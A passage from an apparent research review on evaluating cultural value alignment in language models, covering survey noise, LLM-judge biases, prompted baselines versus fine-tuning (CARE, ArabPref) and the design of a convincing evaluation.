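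The tests of the other two assumptions are harder to interpret. A few cultural dimensions were a poor guide to how countries group together on all six, but this was equally true of people's answers and the models'. This is a good reason not to infer a model's values, or a person's, from three questions about religion. In the steerability test, models told to answer as someone from a given country were about six times as far from people's answers as the countries were from one another, and still about twice as far with an optimized prompt. If the human figures are national averages, as they seem to be, most individuals would fail this test too, because a person picks "agree" or "disagree" while an average falls somewhere between.

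Results can also depend on whether a survey offers a neutral option. An earlier study forced GPT-4o to choose whose lives to save and concluded that it valued people of some nationalities more than others. When Khan and colleagues used a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o again favored some countries, but on a five-point scale it answered "no preference" every time. The survey alone can't show whether the neutral answer is a polite habit that hides a real preference, or whether the forced choice created a preference that would never affect GPT-4o's behavior elsewhere.

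They recommend that researchers register their methods in advance, so that nobody can choose the format that gives the best result. They also recommend that others try to overturn a finding by varying how the test is run. They think such surveys have some value, and accept that the three assumptions may hold in narrower settings.

A later study put a number on the problem. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave twelve models ten survey questions under 30 versions of the instructions, which varied in tone and in how they described the respondent. For each model and question they calculated

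noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between wordings) / variation between models

A ratio above 1 means the noise is larger than the typical difference between models. This happened in 49 of 117 cases, or 42%. Changing only the tone moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units on the Inglehart–Welzel map, about the distance between some countries. AceGPT, the only Arabic-focused model in the study, refused to answer the question about national pride, so it could not be placed on the map.

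The ratio is a strict test of whether a survey can distinguish between models, but it can overstate the problem when models are compared with people. Suppose the models' average answers to a ten-point question have a standard deviation of 0.2, and rewording the question changes one model's answer by 0.3. The ratio is 1.5, but a change of 0.3 matters little if countries differ by several points. The broad result held despite the noise, since all ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place fell in the self-expression half of the map, where Western countries tend to be.

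A localization project can cancel some of this noise by asking the model the same questions in the same wordings before and after training. It still has to show that training changes the answers more than rewording the questions does, and that the change extends beyond surveys. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) cites research by Shen and others that compared three ways of eliciting a model's values and found that the results correlated only weakly with the model's behavior in value-laden scenarios.

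### What a correlation with human ratings leaves open

LLM judges can grade actual advice, and their agreement with people looks high. In CARE, GPT-4o's grades had a correlation of 0.93 with native speakers'. That is as good as the agreement between two groups of native speakers, which ranged from 0.89 to 0.93. The ArabPref paper reports rank correlations above 0.60, and its separate figures are more informative:

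| What GPT-4o graded | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural appropriateness | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| General quality | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Fluency | 0.90 | 0.74 |

In both languages, GPT-4o agreed with people least about the thing that the project wanted to change.

A correlation also depends on how much the answers differ. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points and the judge adds a random error of 1 point, the correlation will be about 0.93. If the answers are closer in quality and the standard deviation is 0.5, the same judge's correlation falls to about 0.45. A comparison of one model before and after a little training may be nearer to the second case.

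Random errors mostly average out over 150 questions, but a consistent bias does not. If a judge gives every long answer an extra half point, training that makes answers longer will raise the score on every question. Human raters may also favor long answers, in which case their scores will correlate highly with the judge's because both reward length. Running the judge again doesn't reveal the bias. Liang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade 200 responses three times, and the grades were almost identical (a kappa of 0.95), as they would be if it had repeated the same bias each time.

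The grader's instructions also affect what a check measures. For CARE's questions about cultural entities and opinions, GPT-4o had to grade accuracy, depth and relevance against a reference answer written by a person. These criteria suit a question about what Chinese people think of stinky tofu, but they mostly measure knowledge. In ArabPref, GPT-4o graded cultural fit and general quality separately, yet in 51 of 54 results for the three open models, the quality grade was between 0.11 and 0.27 points above the cultural one. Because the two grades rise and fall together so closely, they probably measure much the same thing.

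The grading format also affects which model a judge favors. When answers were graded separately, the Jais model trained on both ArabPref and CARE averaged 4.34 in Arabic, compared with 3.71 for the version trained on CARE alone. When GPT-4o compared the two models' answers side by side, it preferred the CARE-only version by 49.6% to 42.6%, so a developer could report either model as the better one.

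### When related models write, label and grade

The risk of shared bias grows when a project uses one family of models for several tasks. AceGPT is the clearest case, since it relied on OpenAI's models from writing example answers to grading the results.

CARE has a milder version of the problem despite its human raters. GPT-4o wrote one of the nine answers they rated for each question, and it was among the strongest of the nine models, so its answers were probably often the chosen ones. DPO then trained the smaller models to answer more like GPT-4o, which also graded the results. The human reference answers reduce the risk of bias, but GPT-4o may still have favored its own style. ArabPref avoids part of the problem because its judge comes from a different company than Gemini, which drafted its pairs and reference answers. The evidence that CARB scores predict better models also relies on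 GPT-4o's grades.

Using a judge from a different model family is an easy precaution, but models from different companies are trained on much of the same text and may share the same biases. Having people from the country grade the final answers is a stronger remedy.

Native speakers notice stiff or translated phrasing at once, so they may prefer a model that writes more naturally even if its advice has not changed. The scholars in Qatar compared answers without knowing their source and still tended to prefer longer ones. It helps to ask raters separately whether an answer is accurate, sounds natural and is good advice for someone in their country. If only the first two ratings improve, the training has taught facts and tone rather than values.

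### Tell the untuned model the country first

A fair test should also compare the tuned model with an untuned one whose instructions include a sentence about the user, because an institution could add that sentence instead of tuning. Most studies compare a tuned model with the same model before tuning and give neither any information about the user.

Wedgwood and colleagues measured how such a sentence changes answers to their 101 WVS questions. They tried four prompts for 13 combinations of language and country. The first used only the local language, the second had the user say "I am from Egypt", the third told the model to answer as if it were Egyptian, and the fourth asked how an Egyptian would answer. The table shows how much closer each prompt moved the model's answers to real people's, compared with its plain English answers. Negative numbers mean the answers moved further away.

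| Model | Local language | User's country | Role-play | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |

Asking GPT-5.4 for a prediction closed about a fifth of the gap without any training. It helped more in the three Arab countries, by 0.114 on average. Switching languages did not bring the answers much closer, although *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that it can significantly improve the match with a country's opinions.

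The same prompt moved Jais 2, an Arabic model, slightly away from Arab respondents (−0.022). The measure is each model's improvement on its own starting point, and a local model may start closer, so this result doesn't show that Jais 2 fits Arab respondents worse than GPT-5.4 does.

These results also contain the best argument for tuning. When the user named a country, GPT-5.4's answers moved by an average of 0.17 from its plain English ones, but they ended up only 0.007 closer to those of people there. That leaves room for training to improve what a model says by default. To show that it has, a project needs four results: the untuned and the tuned model, each with and without the instruction. CARE has all four, with an instruction to answer as a native of the country:

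| Model and language | Untuned | Untuned, with instruction | Tuned | Tuned, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chinese | 3.78 | 4.09 | 4.89 | 5.09 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Chinese | 7.29 | 7.94 | 7.61 | 7.88 |
| Mistral 7B, Arabic | 2.11 | 2.51 | 2.39 | 2.36 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Arabic | 5.33 | 4.07 | 5.85 | 5.94 |

Tuning clearly improved Llama beyond what the instruction alone achieved. It did not do so for Qwen and Mistral, which scored best with the instruction alone. Gemma's Arabic result is unusual because the instruction made the untuned model much worse. Over the other eleven combinations of model and language, tuning added an average of 0.37 points without the instruction and 0.23 with it. A one-sentence instruction could therefore have provided more than a third of tuning's apparent benefit.

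### What a convincing test would look like

To show a change in values, a project could train a model on some subjects, such as hospitality and work, and test it on others, such as marriage and inheritance. The original and tuned models would both answer each question in several wordings, with and without naming the user's country. People from more than one region and religion in that country would then compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Distinguishing their preference from an even split would take about 400 independent comparisons if they preferred the tuned model 55% of the time, or about 100 if they preferred it 60% of the time.

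Two further checks would help detect side effects. An ordinary exam in the local language and in English would show whether the model had lost other abilities. A measure of spread, such as dispersion retention, would show whether the model's answers had come to reflect less disagreement. Spread between countries also matters. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for every country clustered near the middle of the scale, so a model can seem to fit a country just because its people's answers are also near the middle.

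CARE and ArabPref, the two largest tests of cultural preference data, each met part of this standard:

| Requirement | CARE | ArabPref |
|---|---|---|
| Topics absent from training | Partly: new questions of the same five types, and two outside tests | Partly: new combinations of country and topic |
| Blind raters from the country | No: GPT-4o graded the tuned models | No: GPT-4o graded the tuned models |
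| Several prompt formats | Yes: plain, step-by-step and role-play | No: two kinds of task, with one basic format for each |
| Prompted baseline | Yes | Yes: the questions name the country |
| General-ability check | Yes, for Llama, whose English exam score stayed at about 69% | No |
| Measure of spread | No | No |

Other studies include some of the missing checks. The scholars in Qatar rated answers to new questions blind, but they had helped write the standard. Native speakers judged AceGPT's answers, but the questions were general. Adilazuarda and colleagues tested their survey-trained models on exam questions. Ziaei measured spread on new survey items, but the model was imitating respondents instead of giving advice.

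The most important missing check is blind rating by local people, which would have taken little extra work. Guo and colleagues had native speakers rate about 31,700 answers to build CARE. With another 400 comparisons in each language, native speakers could also have judged the models trained on it.
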